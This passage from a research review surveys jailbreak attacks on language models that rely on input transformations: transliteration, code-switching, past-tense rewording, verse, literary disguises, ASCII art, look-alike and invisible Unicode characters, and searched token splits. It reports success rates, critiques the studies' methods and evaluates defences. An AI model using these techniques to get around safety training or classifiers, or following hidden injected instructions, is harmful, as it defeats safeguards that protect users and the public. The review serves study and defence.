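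Transliteration produced the most striking results. Aya failed to refuse 14% of the requests in ordinary Korean and 98% in Korean written with Latin letters. For Hindi on Llama, the rate rose from 15% to 99%. Transliteration changes neither the words nor the amount of Korean or Hindi text in the world, so the script must matter separately from the language, though it is less clear how. Small models may misread romanised Korean and answer some other question, which the scoring would again count as a success.

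Ifebi and colleagues conclude that vulnerability to transliteration depends on script, because success rates fell to nearly zero in languages that already use the Latin alphabet. That drop is odd, because converting Yoruba to Latin letters should change little beyond its accents, yet the attack's success rate against Qwen in Yoruba fell from 75% to 0%. Unless removing the accents somehow made Qwen refuse the requests, the conversion or the scoring may be faulty.

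Code-switching worked more evenly across languages, with success rates on Llama of 82% for Yoruba, 85% for Zulu and 46% for Guarani. It keeps most of the request in English, which helps the model answer fluently. But it puts the harmful words in the low-resource language, and a model that misinterprets them can answer a harmless request instead.

### Recognising harm without refusing it

Transcripts alone cannot show whether a model failed to detect the harm in a translated request or detected it and answered anyway. Ifebi and colleagues therefore trained probes on the models' internal activity to distinguish the harmful requests from their harmless counterparts. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the probes scored at least 0.85 from the early layers on in all but the lowest-resource languages, including languages where the model often failed to refuse. For Yoruba and Zulu,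 the scores fell towards chance in the later layers.

This suggests two different failures. In a language such as Hindi or Turkish, the model represents the harm, but the signal is too weak or in the wrong form to trigger a refusal. That would be direct evidence that safety training tied refusal to something narrower than meaning. In Yoruba and Zulu, the model seems not to represent the harm. Its failure to refuse is then weak evidence about its safety training, and it may not understand the request well enough to give dangerous help. The probe results are only suggestive, because a probe can find information that the model never uses.

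Other studies indicate that models use much of the same mechanism to refuse in different languages. Wang and colleagues (2025), whose work Ifebi and colleagues build on, found a pattern of activity that controls refusal in English and works almost as well in other languages. Poppi and colleagues (2025) found that further training that damages a model's safety in one language also damages it in others. Upadhayay and Behzadan (2025) found in *Tongue-Tied* that teaching models a new language can do some damage even when the training text is harmless. If refusal is largely shared across languages, developers should not need separate safety data for every language, but they would need to get the model to recognise harm in each one.

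### What narrows the gap

Deng and colleagues found that prompts in low-resource languages produced unsafe answers about three times as often as prompts in high-resource ones. The obvious remedy is to add safety training data in more languages, and they reported in 2024 that this helped. But *MULBERE* (Dunca, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) reports that this kind of fix made models less capable and did not generalise well to languages outside the training set.

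Dunca and colleagues tried adversarial training instead. An algorithm disturbs the model's internal activity to make a harmful answer as likely as possible, and the model learns to refuse anyway. They trained Llama 2 7B this way in English, Spanish, Korean, Arabic, Swahili and Amharic, with a round of ordinary chat data after each language to preserve the model's abilities. They left out Mandarin, Greek and Vietnamese to test whether the effect would spread to languages not used in the training.

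With English chat data, the attack success rate fell from 5.5% to 2.0% in Mandarin, from 5.9% to 0.1% in Greek, and from 5.8% to 0.4% in Vietnamese. When the chat data was multilingual, the Mandarin rate did not improve, possibly because a weak translation program had produced that data. Scores on a standard exam-style benchmark stayed about the same or rose slightly, but the benchmark does not measure over-refusal.

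Dunca and colleagues report an average reduction of 75% across the six training languages, but their study provides much less evidence about low-resource languages. The rates in Swahili and Amharic started at 0.5% and 0.4%, so they had almost no room to fall, and the automated judge was unreliable in both languages. The study also leaves unclear how well safety training in English alone transfers to other languages. Adversarial training in English cut the rate in Greek to 1.4% but raised it in Mandarin to 6.9%. It also raised the rate in English from 4.7% to 7.0%, so the training itself may have gone wrong.

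Checking the answer is an alternative to retraining the model. Atil and colleagues prompted models to judge their own replies. This eliminated Claude Sonnet 4's unsafe HarmBench answers to the optimised prompt in Swahili and cut GPT-4o's rate of unsafe answers to it in Bengali from 82% to about 25%. It barely helped Llama 3.1 70B against the same attack in Bengali or Telugu, and it raised Qwen2.5 7B's rate of unsafe answers to plain AdvBench requests in English from 0.6% to about 9%. Across all the models, the languages that were least safe before the check tended to remain so afterwards.

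They also trained a small multilingual classifier on Qwen2.5 7B's replies to plain requests. It transferred well to jailbroken replies from all six models. On the other models' replies to plain requests, the best version caught 89% of the unsafe ones, but 45% of the replies it flagged were safe.

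## Past tense, verse and other rewordings

A harmful request in the past tense is still ordinary English, so if a model refuses the request in the present tense but answers it in the past tense, neither weak comprehension nor a shortage of English safety data can explain the difference.

### How rewording differs from encoding

The model doesn't have to decode a reworded request, so rewording can work on small models and is likely to produce better answers. *Jailbreak-Tuning* (2025) found that for many attacks using ciphers and low-resource languages, the harmful answers were much less useful than the models' refusal rates would suggest, probably because those formats damage the reply.

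Safeguards also fail differently against rewordings. A gibberish filter won't catch a past-tense question because the question is ordinary language. An input classifier can read the question, unlike a cipher, so the question gets past only if the classifier mislabels it as harmless.

Rewording makes the attack less precise because it may change what the request asks for. "Write a bread recipe" could become "How did people write bread recipes?", which a model can answer with a history of cookbooks. When the original request is harmful, such an answer is of little use to the attacker, although a lenient judge may still count it as a success.

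### The past-tense attack

The main evidence on tense comes from *Does Refusal Training in LLMs Generalize to the Past Tense?* (Andriushchenko and Flammarion, 2024). It used 100 harmful requests in ten categories from JailbreakBench, a public test set. GPT-3.5 Turbo rewrote each request as a question about the past. The target model received up to 20 rewrites of each request, and the attack succeeded if at least one got a harmful answer. The attack did not adapt the rewrites to the target's replies or use any other jailbreak technique.

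They used three judges: GPT-4, Llama-3 70B and a rule-based check. The figures below are GPT-4's verdicts unless marked otherwise.

| Model | Direct request | Past tense | Past tense, Llama judge | Future tense |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 8B | 0% | 27% | 9% | 11% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0% | 53% | 25% | 5% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0% | 74% | 47% | 25% |
| Gemma-2 9B | 0% | 74% | 51% | 59% |
| Phi-3-Mini | 6% | 82% | 41% | 39% |
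| GPT-4o mini | 1% | 83% | 66% | 42% |
| GPT-4o | 1% | 88% | 65% | 61% |
| o1-mini | 3% | 84% | 50% | 45% |
| o1-preview | 2% | 78% | 50% | 56% |
| R2D2 | 23% | 98% | 56% | 94% |

The success rate rose on every model under all three judges, but the size of the increase varied by judge. The Llama judge, whose instructions required specific details, halved Claude's figure and cut Llama-3 8B's to a third. The rule-based check gave 73% for GPT-4o and 61% for Claude. It is probably the least reliable of the three, since it counted 34% of the direct requests to GPT-4o mini as successes, while the other two judges each counted 1%.

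Extra attempts explain only part of the effect. The first rewrite succeeded on 57% of the requests to GPT-4o. If every request had a 57% chance on every try, 20 tries would have succeeded on practically all of them, but success rates often began to level off after about ten. Some requests must therefore have been much more resistant than others. More tries may still work on these, since a separate run with 100 tries succeeded on all 50 AdvBench requests it used.

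Andriushchenko and Flammarion gave Llama-3 8B a long system prompt that stressed safety, while most of the other models had a generic one or none, so its low figure is not a fair measure of its training.

Resistance to an older attack did not carry over to the past tense. Andriushchenko and Flammarion also tried gibberish suffixes that other researchers had optimised on a different model. According to the Llama judge, the suffixes succeeded on 47% of the requests to GPT-3.5 Turbo and 1% of those to the newer GPT-4o, while the past tense succeeded on 47% and 65% respectively. R2D2's developers had trained it specifically against Greedy Coordinate Gradient, the method that produces such suffixes, but it had the highest past-tense success rate of all the models. It was also the least resistant before any rewording, answering 23% of the direct requests.

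OpenAI's o1 models write out their reasoning before they answer, and the company had trained that reasoning on its usage policies. In successful attacks, the summary of the reasoning often included a statement that the question might be harmful, but the model answered anyway because the question was about history. The answers tended to be less specific than those of other models, and some contained only general information of little use to an attacker.

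The o1 models also had input filters, separate from the models' own refusals. These filters blocked an average of 78% of the direct requests but only 27% of the past-tense ones, even though the rewrites hid nothing in the text and had not been designed to avoid the filters.

### Where the past tense failed, and why

For most models, the attack worked almost every time on requests about hacking, fraud, economic harm and government decisions. It worked less often on harassment, disinformation and sexual content. Andriushchenko and Flammarion suggest that requests in these last three categories contain more conspicuous words, which are enough to trigger a refusal.

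The type of request may matter as well. They noticed that the attack did poorly on very specific tasks, such as writing a poem in praise of a particular event, and better when the attacker wanted general knowledge. Asking how people did something naturally leads to an explanation of a method, so it is a poor way to get a finished piece of writing, which is what someone producing harassment or disinformation usually wants.

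The future tense also raised success rates, but by less on every model, and on Claude 3.5 Sonnet it reached only 5%. The past tense may work better because safety training data contains more harmful requests about future or hypothetical events, or because models treat questions about the past as more innocent. The published appendix repeats the past-tense rewriting instructions where the future-tense ones should be, probably by mistake, so readers can't check how comparable the two sets of questions were. *PAST2HARM* (Mukhopadhyay, 2026) found the same ranking of tenses in three image generators, using an attack that adapts to refusals.

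The second explanation is plausible because changing the tense does alter the evidence about what the user wants. People have many legitimate reasons to ask how something was done, so a model is not obviously wrong to become somewhat more willing to discuss the subject. It goes wrong when it supplies the same detail that it would refuse to give as instructions.

Andriushchenko and Flammarion favour a gap in training data as the explanation. They argue that refusal training carries over between languages, because models represent the same idea similarly in each, but not between tenses, which need distinct representations. They did not examine the models' internals to test this. They also overstate how well refusal training carries over between languages, since GPT-4 often answered harmful requests in Zulu and Scots Gaelic.

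### Repairing the past tense

If missing training data caused the failure, adding the data should fix it. Andriushchenko and Flammarion tested this by fine-tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's service. They trained the model on 394 past-tense rewrites of 50 of the requests, each paired with the same short refusal, and kept the other 50 requests for testing. They also mixed in ordinary conversations to stop the model from refusing too much, and varied the number of these to produce four versions of the model.

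| Refusals in the training mix | Past-tense success | Over-refusal |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 74% | 3% |
| 2% | 24% | 6% |
| 5% | 0% | 22% |
| 10% | 2% | 32% |
| 30% | 0% | 61% |

Over-refusal is the share of 100 borderline but harmless requests that the model refused. The version with 2% refusals resisted the attack better with little added over-refusal. It beat Llama-3 8B on both measures, which had a past-tense attack success rate of 27% and refused 19% of the harmless requests. Stopping the attack completely meant refusing more than a fifth of the harmless requests, although Andriushchenko and Flammarion expect that more data would improve the trade-off.

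The repair worked on requests that were not in the training data, so the model had learned more than to refuse the specific requests it was trained on. Examples based on 50 requests were enough to stop this transformation, at least on similar requests that the same model had rewritten. This is good evidence that the original training had simply left out the past tense.

It is unclear whether the model learned that a harmful request remains harmful in the past tense or learned to refuse past-tense questions that sound alarming. Harmless historical questions on sensitive subjects, such as how forgers were caught in the 1920s, would help distinguish the two, but the over-refusal test did not put its harmless requests into the past tense. Andriushchenko and Flammarion also did not test the repaired models on the future tense, verse, ciphers or any other transformation.

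A related experiment gives some reason to doubt that such training generalizes far. *Jailbreak Defense in a Narrow Domain* (2024) describes how researchers trained three versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo to refuse known jailbreaks for bomb-making requests, then attacked them with PAIR, in which one language model keeps rewriting a request in response to the target's refusals. PAIR had obtained 338 suspect answers from the original model, but it obtained only one, a false alarm, from the three retrained versions combined. However, all three remained vulnerable to a different kind of attack.

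The side effects of the repair also vary between models. In *ASGuard*, Park, Park and Kang (2025) repeated the repair on four small open-weight models and measured over-refusal on harmless requests that are easily mistaken for harmful ones. With 5% refusals in the training data, the past-tense attack's success rate on Llama-3.1-8B fell from 42% to 21%, while over-refusal rose from 29% to 51%. With 30% refusals, the attack's success rate fell to 3% and over-refusal rose to 80%. Qwen2.5-7B barely improved with 5% refusals, and with 30% it refused 98.5% of the harmless requests. With 5% refusals, Gemma-2-9B stopped answering the attacks, but its score on a general knowledge test fell from 72% to 43%.

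Park and colleagues then tried a more targeted repair. They compared the models' internal activity when the past-tense attack succeeded and when it failed, and found a few attention heads (components that move information between words) that were involved mainly in the successes. They learned how to scale the output of these heads so that the models refused, trained the rest of each model to refuse with the scaling in place, and then removed the scaling.

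On Llama-3.1-8B, this cut the success rate of past-tense attacks to 8% and preserved general knowledge, but refusals of difficult harmless requests still rose to 67%. It also reduced the success rate of gibberish suffixes from 15% to 1%, and of an attack based on formal logic from 30% to 13%. These gains are hard to attribute to better recognition of harm, because a model that refuses so many harmless requests will resist most attacks better.

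### Requests in verse

Putting a request into verse changes it more than switching its tense does, because verse usually replaces direct wording with imagery. For the best-known study, *Adversarial Poetry as a Universal Single-Turn Jailbreak Mechanism in Large Language Models* (2025), Bisconti, Prandi and colleagues wrote 20 poems in English and Italian, each a short scene ending in an explicit instruction. A harmless sample describes a baker's oven in rhyming couplets and then asks how to make a layered cake. The real poems were about weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, manipulation and loss of control over AI.

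The researchers sent each poem once to 25 models from nine companies. On average, 62% of the answers were unsafe. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave unsafe answers to all 20 poems, Claude Opus 4.1 to seven, GPT-5 to two and GPT-5 nano to none. Three open-weight models judged the answers by majority vote, and human annotators checked a sample of 600.

The 62% figure cannot show how much the verse contributed, because Bisconti and colleagues give no results for the same 20 requests in prose. They also call the poems their "top 20", which suggests they chose the most successful from a larger set.

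Their second experiment properly compared harmful prompts with versions in verse. They used DeepSeek-R1 to turn 1,200 harmful prompts from AILuminate, a safety benchmark by the industry group MLCommons, into poems, with five of the hand-written poems as style examples. The share of unsafe answers rose from 8.1% for the original prompts to 43.1% for the poems.

| Developer | Prose | Verse |
|---|---|---|
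| DeepSeek | 9.9% | 72.0% |
| Mistral AI | 21.9% | 70.7% |
| Google | 8.9% | 65.8% |
| Qwen | 6.3% | 62.2% |
| Moonshot AI | 6.1% | 52.2% |
| Meta | 8.3% | 46.5% |
| xAI | 11.9% | 35.0% |
| OpenAI | 1.8% | 8.7% |
| Anthropic | 2.1% | 5.2% |

In the study, verse increased unsafe answers about fivefold on average. The widely repeated claim of an 18-fold increase fits only the most extreme case, Qwen3-Max, which went from 2.9% to 55.4%. Despite the study's title, the effect was not universal. Claude Haiku 4.5 gave fewer unsafe answers to verse (0.6%) than to prose (2.3%). Sexual content showed the smallest increase of any category and was also one of the categories where the past tense worked poorly.

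All three judges in this experiment were also among the models tested, and one of them, DeepSeek-R1, wrote the poems. The judges counted a response as unsafe if it engaged compliantly with a harmful request, even if it gave no usable instructions. These choices affect the absolute rates more than the comparison between prose and verse, because the same judges scored both.

*Adversarial versification in portuguese as a jailbreak operator in LLMs* (Queiroz, 2025) is a commentary and reports no tests in Portuguese. Its most useful objection is that Bisconti and colleagues did not separate metre, rhyme, metaphor and unusual vocabulary. It also criticises their use of language models to write the poems and judge the answers. Bisconti and colleagues withheld the poems for security reasons, which makes their results difficult to check. Queiroz argues that models may be more vulnerable in Portuguese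 because safety training probably includes fewer Portuguese examples, and that Brazilian forms such as *cordel* and *repente* deserve separate tests.

### What makes verse work

Sorokoletova, Giarrusso and colleagues (2026), in *Metaphor Is Not All Attention Needs*, tried to separate those elements. The one model they tested, the open-weight Qwen3-14B, gave unsafe answers to 10% of the AILuminate prompts in prose and 47% in verse. In 30 pairs of prompts, they removed poetic devices from the verse and added them to the prose. No single device was decisive. Removing rhyme made the model refuse 5 of the 30 poems, while adding rhyme to the prose turned 7 refusals into unsafe answers.

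In those seven cases, however, the effect came from word choice rather than the rhyme itself. Sorokoletova and colleagues had replaced blunt words with rhyming synonyms. When they put the harmful terms back into the poems and took them out of the prose, the model's behaviour changed accordingly. They conclude that verse works because odd style and softer vocabulary add up.

This seems to conflict with the finding in *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* that removing trigger words hardly affected refusals. Both results may hold if plain language still makes the purpose obvious without the alarming words, while a poem leaves more of it to interpretation. Thirty pairs on one model are too few to settle the question.

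The model processed verse differently from prose. A simple classifier could tell the two apart 98.5% of the time from the model's attention patterns, which record how strongly it draws on each part of the prompt. The same patterns predicted whether an answer would be safe only about 66% of the time. Teaching a model to recognise verse would therefore not be enough to block these jailbreaks, unless the developer wanted it to refuse poems in general.

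The automatic conversion changes more than the style. Sorokoletova and colleagues also used DeepSeek-R1 and instructed it to mask the request and ask for practical guidance. This could have made vague prompts more concrete, and the poems averaged 3.3 times the length of the prose. These additions may explain some of the rise from 10% to 47%.

A smaller set of 20 pairs, each a poem and its prose version, supports that suspicion. Sorokoletova and colleagues labelled the answers by hand and found seven unsafe answers to the poems and six to the prose. Verse had almost no effect in this test, though it covered only one model, with step-by-step reasoning switched off. The original 20 poems lacked this kind of comparison.

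### Literary disguises on newer models

The same research group, Icaro Lab in Italy, has since tested rewrites that add a task. *From Adversarial Poetry to Adversarial Tales* (Bisconti, Galisai and colleagues, 2026) puts the harmful content in a cyberpunk story whose plot the model has to analyse using categories that the folklorist Vladimir Propp devised for Russian folktales. The reported success rate was 71.3% across 26 models, although in one table that figure is the rate for the ten best prompts. Claude models, which had mostly resisted the automatically converted poems, gave unsafe answers to 47.5% of the tales.

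*Adversarial Humanities Benchmark* (Galisai, Cifani et al., 2026) extended the idea to five disguises and 31 models. The disguises include the folktale analysis, a theological debate and a memoir that the model must psychoanalyse. The rate of unsafe answers was 3.8% for direct requests and ranged from 36.8% (the memoir) to 64.7% (the theological debate) for disguised ones. Averaged over the disguises, the rate was 9% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, 16% for Claude Opus 4.6, 30% for GPT-5.4 and 73% for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

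These rates are high for models released in 2026, but they do not measure the effect of style alone. The analysis task gives the model a competing goal, as Galisai and colleagues intended, so the attack combines both of Wei and colleagues' explanations for jailbreaks. The judges also had instructions to call an answer unsafe when in doubt. Queiroz expected experimental prose to work better than verse because it is harder to recognise as a disguise. The stream-of-consciousness memoir, the closest of the five to that kind of prose, was the least effective, though it is only a loose test of the prediction.

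### Encodings and rewordings on the same models

Recent models resist ciphers more consistently than they resist rewording. *aiXamine* (2026) scores models from 0 to 100, with higher scores for greater resistance.

| Model | Ciphers | PAIR |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 | 99.9 | 96 |
| GPT-5 | 96.8 | 75 |
| Grok 4.1 | 97.1 | 38 |
| Gemini 3 | 96.2 | 20 |
| GPT-4o | 64.9 | 5 |

All four newer models score above 96 on ciphers, but their PAIR scores range from 20 to 96. A good cipher score doesn't reliably predict how a model will handle a readable request with a different framing. However, PAIR adapts after each refusal, which makes it a much stronger attack than a fixed rule, so the scores in the table overstate the difference between encoding and rewording alone.

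*Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026) comes closer to a fair comparison because it includes an attack that rewrites each request once, persuasively, without seeing any reply. This attack succeeded on 3.0% of 7,826 requests to Claude Opus 4.8 and 0.4% of those to Claude Fable 5. Six fixed methods, including Base64, ciphers and a role-play template, succeeded in 0.17% of attempts on Opus 4.8 and 0.04% on Fable 5. Franco counted an attempt as a success only if at least four of five judge models agreed.

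Persuasion's success rate on Opus 4.8 is about 18 times that of the fixed methods, but the fixed methods' rate is counted per try, with six tries per request. Their 80 successes amount to 1.0% of requests if each came from a different request, which reduces the gap to a factor of three. The same correction reduces it to a factor of two on Fable 5. Persuasion reached 7.6% on the newer Fable 5.1, where Franco used a different attacking model and did not run the fixed methods. Even that rate is far below the threshold that Timm and colleagues set for a universal jailbreak, and their search found none on Opus 4.8.

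## ASCII art, look-alike characters and unusual token splits

ASCII art, look-alike characters and unusual token splits leave a request's words the same for a human reader, but the model receives different characters, or the same characters divided into different tokens. These methods differ from rewording, which changes the words but uses ordinary characters.

### ArtPrompt

ASCII art draws pictures, including large letters, with ordinary keyboard characters. This is an L:

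```
#
#
#
####
```

The model receives this as a sequence of number signs and line breaks, and only their arrangement forms a letter. Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2024) used the idea in a jailbreak called ArtPrompt. The attacker finds the few words likely to trigger a refusal, draws them in ASCII art, and leaves the rest of the request in plain text. In "How do I bake bread?", only "bread" would become a drawing. The attack takes little effort because a request contains few words worth masking and free software draws the letters.

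Jiang and colleagues first tested how well models read ASCII art. Their benchmark has 8,424 single letters and digits in many fonts, and 8,000 sequences of two to four characters. GPT-4 did best but identified only 25% of the single characters and 3% of the sequences. The largest Llama 2 model identified 10% of the single characters, and the smallest identified 1%. Showing the models solved examples or asking them to reason step by step helped little.

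A model that can't read the drawing can still guess the word from the rest of the sentence, as a person could with "How do I bake ____?". Jiang and colleagues relied on this when they attacked five models with 50 AdvBench requests. They counted an answer as a success only if GPT-4 gave it a harmfulness score of 5 out of 5. The last two columns of the table below show results for the any-font attack against two defences.

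| Model | Direct request | Best single font | Any font | Any font, paraphrased | Any font, retokenized |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0% | 72% | 78% | 70% | 54% |
| GPT-4 | 0% | 16% | 32% | 36% | 56% |
| Claude 2 | 0% | 20% | 52% | 8% | 30% |
| Gemini Pro | 6% | 60% | 76% | 52% | 86% |
| Llama 2 7B | 0% | 14% | 20% | 30% | 32% |
| Average | 1% | 36% | 52% | 39% | 52% |

Jiang and colleagues say the attack needs one iteration because the attacker can send all the versions at once. But each version is a separate try, and a later study put ArtPrompt's budget at up to 150 queries per request. The best-font column is closer to the result of a single try, but it uses the font that turned out to work best.

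A perplexity filter, which catches gibberish suffixes, lowered the any-font average only from 52% to 50%. ASCII art may pass the filter because long runs of the same symbol are easy to predict.

Paraphrasing, in which another model rewrites the prompt before the target model sees it, can destroy the ASCII drawing. This defense worked very well for Claude 2 but seemed to make GPT-4 and Llama 2 slightly more vulnerable. The GPT-4 result may be noise, since a difference of four percentage points is only two answers out of 50.

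The retokenization defence splits the prompt into unusual tokens to try to break up an attacker's carefully chosen string. It helped GPT-3.5 and Claude 2 but made the other three models more vulnerable. Jiang and colleagues suggest that the spaces it adds create a new font. Another possible explanation is that unusual tokens themselves weaken refusals.

### Whether the model has to read the drawing

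Jiang and colleagues blame the vulnerability on models' poor reading of ASCII art. To test this, they trained GPT-3.5 on part of their benchmark, which raised its recognition accuracy from 10% to 72%. The share of answers with the highest harmfulness score then fell from 72% to 64%. This drop of four answers out of 50 is weak evidence that better reading prevents the attack.

But they also found that stacking the letters vertically, which they think makes the drawings harder to read, cut the average success rate from 52% to 31%.

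In *ArtPerception*, Yang, Cheng and colleagues (2025) based their attack on the opposite assumption, that the model should read the drawing as well as possible. They first showed each target model harmless random letters in 20 fonts, with various kinds of help, to find the presentation it read most accurately. Llama-3 8B's accuracy without help ranged from 0% to 64.5% depending on the font, and a one-letter clue raised the best result to 73.5%. They then attacked each model with its best presentation, trying each request once.

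Across eight ways of presenting the drawing to Llama-3 8B, attacks succeeded more often when the model read the drawing more accurately. The correlation was 0.72 when only exact readings counted and 0.81 when partly correct ones did too. Reading accuracy had no significant correlation with whether the model complied at all. The sample is small, but the pattern makes sense if the drawing gets past the refusal whether or not the model can read it, and the model has to read it correctly to give a harmful answer.

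Yang and colleagues also re-ran ArtPrompt on the same 160 harmful requests, with GPT-4o as the judge.

| Model | Direct request | ArtPrompt | ArtPerception |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2 9B | 1.0% | 11.9% | 13.8% |
| Llama-3 8B | 2.3% | 11.4% | 30.0% |
| Mistral 7B | 45.0% | 42.5% | 45.6% |
| Qwen2 7B | 4.1% | 26.9% | 29.4% |

ArtPerception clearly beat ArtPrompt only on Llama-3, and much of that gain came from choosing better words to mask. ArtPerception uses GPT-4o mini to pick the words, and its success rate on Llama-3 fell to 16% when a simpler method picked them. On Mistral, ASCII art added almost nothing, because the model answered nearly half of the harmful requests when asked directly.

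The count of one attempt also excludes preparation. Testing one kind of prompt in all 20 fonts takes 4,000 queries, although these are harmless and give a provider little reason for suspicion.

The settings chosen for Llama-3 also worked on commercial models, succeeding on 61% of the requests to DeepSeek-V3, 41% to GPT-4o and 25% to Claude Sonnet 3.7. Yang and colleagues give no success rates for direct requests to these three models, so it is unknown how much the ASCII art contributed. The models have since had several successors.

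None of the five defences tested stopped the attack. Microsoft's Azure Content Safety, a commercial filter, did best on all three commercial models, cutting the rate to 25% on GPT-4o and 10% on Claude. Llama Guard, Meta's safety classifier, cut the rate on GPT-4o only to 37%. Paraphrasing raised the rate on Llama-3 from 30% to 34%.

### Look-alike characters

Unicode gives each character a number, called its code point, and a font supplies the shape that appears on screen. *Data interference* (Di Cristofaro, 2025), a study of how look-alike characters distort linguistic data, explains that different code points can have the same or nearly the same shape. These look-alikes are called homoglyphs, and spammers were using them long before chatbots existed.

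| On screen | What the computer stores |
|---|---|
| bread | Five ordinary Latin letters |
| brеad | Four Latin letters and a Cyrillic е |
| 𝐛𝐫𝐞𝐚𝐝 | Five bold letters intended for mathematics |
| ʙʀᴇᴀᴅ | Five small capitals intended for phonetics |

*Impact of Non-Standard Unicode Characters on Security and Comprehension* (Daniel and Pal, 2024) tested 15 models on 38 unusual character sets, including mathematical letters, circled letters, upside-down text and Braille. It sorted the results into jailbreaks, hallucinations and failures to understand. Claude 3 Opus had 35 jailbreaks, and GPT-4 and GPT-4o had 30 each. Phi-3 Mini, Gemma 7B, Mixtral 8x7B and Llama 2 70B had one each, mainly because they couldn't read the text. Llama 2, for example, mistook "Can you understand me" in one mathematical alphabet for a question about linear algebra.

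These counts are weak evidence about harmful requests, because Daniel and Pal mostly tried to make models reveal their system prompts and sometimes to make false claims, such as that the Earth is flat. They also pressed the models to reply in the unusual characters, so the attack transformed the answer as well as the request.

The scoring is a more serious problem because the three categories add up to 38 for every model, leaving no category for a model that understood the text and declined. Daniel and Pal describe Claude 3 Opus as the best defended of the leading models, although it had the most jailbreaks.

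Their results fit the comprehension condition, since the models that could read the characters were the ones that misbehaved. A low count isn't necessarily a good sign, because a model may refuse almost everything written in look-alike characters, as Llama-3.1-8B did in Zhang and colleagues' tests.

### Invisible characters and prompt injection

Some Unicode characters have no visible shape. The zero-width joiner, for example, is an instruction to display neighbouring characters as one, and many emoji depend on it. Tag characters form an invisible copy of the basic Latin letters, digits and punctuation. *Data Provenance Auditing of Fine-Tuned Large Language Models with a Text-Preserving Technique* (2025) describes a test of 235 control and formatting characters in a terminal, a text document and a data file. The test identified 130 as invisible, though some may be visible in other programs.

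An attacker can use invisible characters to alter the tokens of a visible request or to hide a separate message. *Imperceptible Jailbreaking against Large Language Models* (2025) does the first by adding variation selectors to the end of a harmful question. These characters normally set which version of the preceding character is displayed. Unicode has 256 of them, and they have no visible effect on ordinary letters, so the question looks unchanged while the model receives many extra tokens.

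In *Reverse CAPTCHA*, Graves (2026) gave five models trivia questions with an invisible instruction to reply with a different, wrong answer. One version wrote the instruction in tag characters. The other spelled it out in binary with two kinds of zero-width character, which turned a 12-character instruction into 96 invisible characters. He also varied how much the system prompt revealed about the encoding and whether the model could run Python programs. These are the shares of replies that gave only the hidden answer.

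| Model | Without Python | With Python |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.8% | 49.2% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 6.7% | 51.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 16.9% | 71.2% |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.1% | 1.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.1% | 20.6% |

A model with Python can decode the message by running a short program instead of recognising it directly, but it still has to detect that there is something to decode. When the system prompt gave no hint, the models followed the instruction at most 1.1% of the time without Python and 11% with it.

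The most effective encoding also depended on the model's developer. With Python and a hint, Claude Opus 4 followed every instruction written in tag characters, while GPT-5.2 followed almost none of these but about 70% of the instructions written in zero-width characters. Graves suspects this is because the companies' models divide text into tokens differently.

His study concerns prompt injection, in which someone other than the user puts instructions in a web page, email or document, and the model follows them when it reads the text on the user's behalf. This differs from a jailbreak, where the user is the attacker rather than the victim.

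Invisibility matters much more for prompt injection than for jailbreaking, because it stops the victim from noticing the instructions. A jailbreaker has only the safeguards and any human reviewer to hide from. However, a jailbreaker can explain the code in the message, whereas someone who controls only a web page can't add a hint to the system prompt. Graves's highest rates therefore overstate the danger from an ordinary malicious page. They also aren't jailbreak rates, because safety training doesn't teach models to refuse to give wrong trivia answers.

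### Unusual token splits

A model's vocabulary contains whole words, parts of words and single characters. Developers usually build it by starting with single characters and repeatedly merging the most frequent neighbouring pair into a new token. The tokenizer, which divides text into tokens, applies these merges in a fixed order, so it always splits the same text the same way.

Many other splits spell the same text. Llama 3's tokenizer divides "penguin" into "p" and "enguin", but "peng" and "uin" are also in its vocabulary. *Stochasticity in Tokenisation Improves Robustness* (Steger, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of "revolution", which could be one token, four pieces such as "re", "v", "ol" and "ution", or ten single letters. The number of possible splits grows exponentially with the length of the text.

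Models see almost only the standard token split in training, but they understand many others. Wolf, Kudriashov and Vaintrob (2026), in *Retokenization Reveals the Gap Between Semantics and Behavior*, attribute this to a model's early layers learning to reassemble words from the fragments that occur in ordinary text. Geh, Shao and Van den Broeck (2025), in *Adversarial Tokenization*, argue that pretraining covers enough text for this understanding to generalize to unusual splits, but safety training covers too little for refusals to generalize as far. This is an especially pure case of mismatched generalization because the text of the request does not change.

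How well models understand unusually split text varies with the model and the task. Steger and colleagues found that random token splits cut the accuracy of a 1-billion-parameter Llama model on letter puzzles by 29.8%. An 8-billion-parameter Llama lost 11.5 percentage points on the puzzles but only 1 to 5 points on most tests of general knowledge and common sense. *Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages* (2026) notes that the main earlier studies used mostly English.

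Geh and colleagues found that random token splits of a single harmful request were enough to make three small open-weight models more compliant. They then wrote a program that searches for better splits by repeatedly trying small changes and keeping the one that makes a chosen compliant opening most probable. They scored the answers with StrongREJECT, a measure from 0 to 1 that gives credit only for relevant answers to the harmful request. These are the average scores on two sets of requests, one of them AdvBench.

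| Model | AdvBench, standard split | AdvBench, searched split | Malicious set, standard split | Malicious set, searched split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 1B | 0.023 | 0.275 | 0.176 | 0.517 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.020 | 0.150 | 0.042 | 0.104 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 0.015 | 0.214 | 0.036 | 0.238 |

The scores are averages, so 0.275 does not mean that 27.5% of the attacks worked. On Llama 3, the token splits found by search beat the three other jailbreaks in the comparison. On OLMo 2, they worked best when combined with AutoDAN, which adds optimised text around the request. The combination scored 0.670 on AdvBench, against 0.239 for AutoDAN alone.

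The same splits also got past safety classifiers more often. Llama Guard missed 3% of the AdvBench requests with the standard token split and 16% with the searched one. ShieldGemma, Google's classifier, missed 53% and 63%, so it offered little protection even with the standard split. These results apply only if the classifier receives the attacker's tokens, because one that tokenizes the text itself would produce the standard split.

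Unlike a low-effort input transformation, the attack requires a search that uses the model's probabilities, which many commercial services do not reveal. Users also cannot enter a token split through a chat window, because the provider's tokenizer would restore the standard one. In practice, the attack threatens open-weight models and any service that accepts tokens directly.

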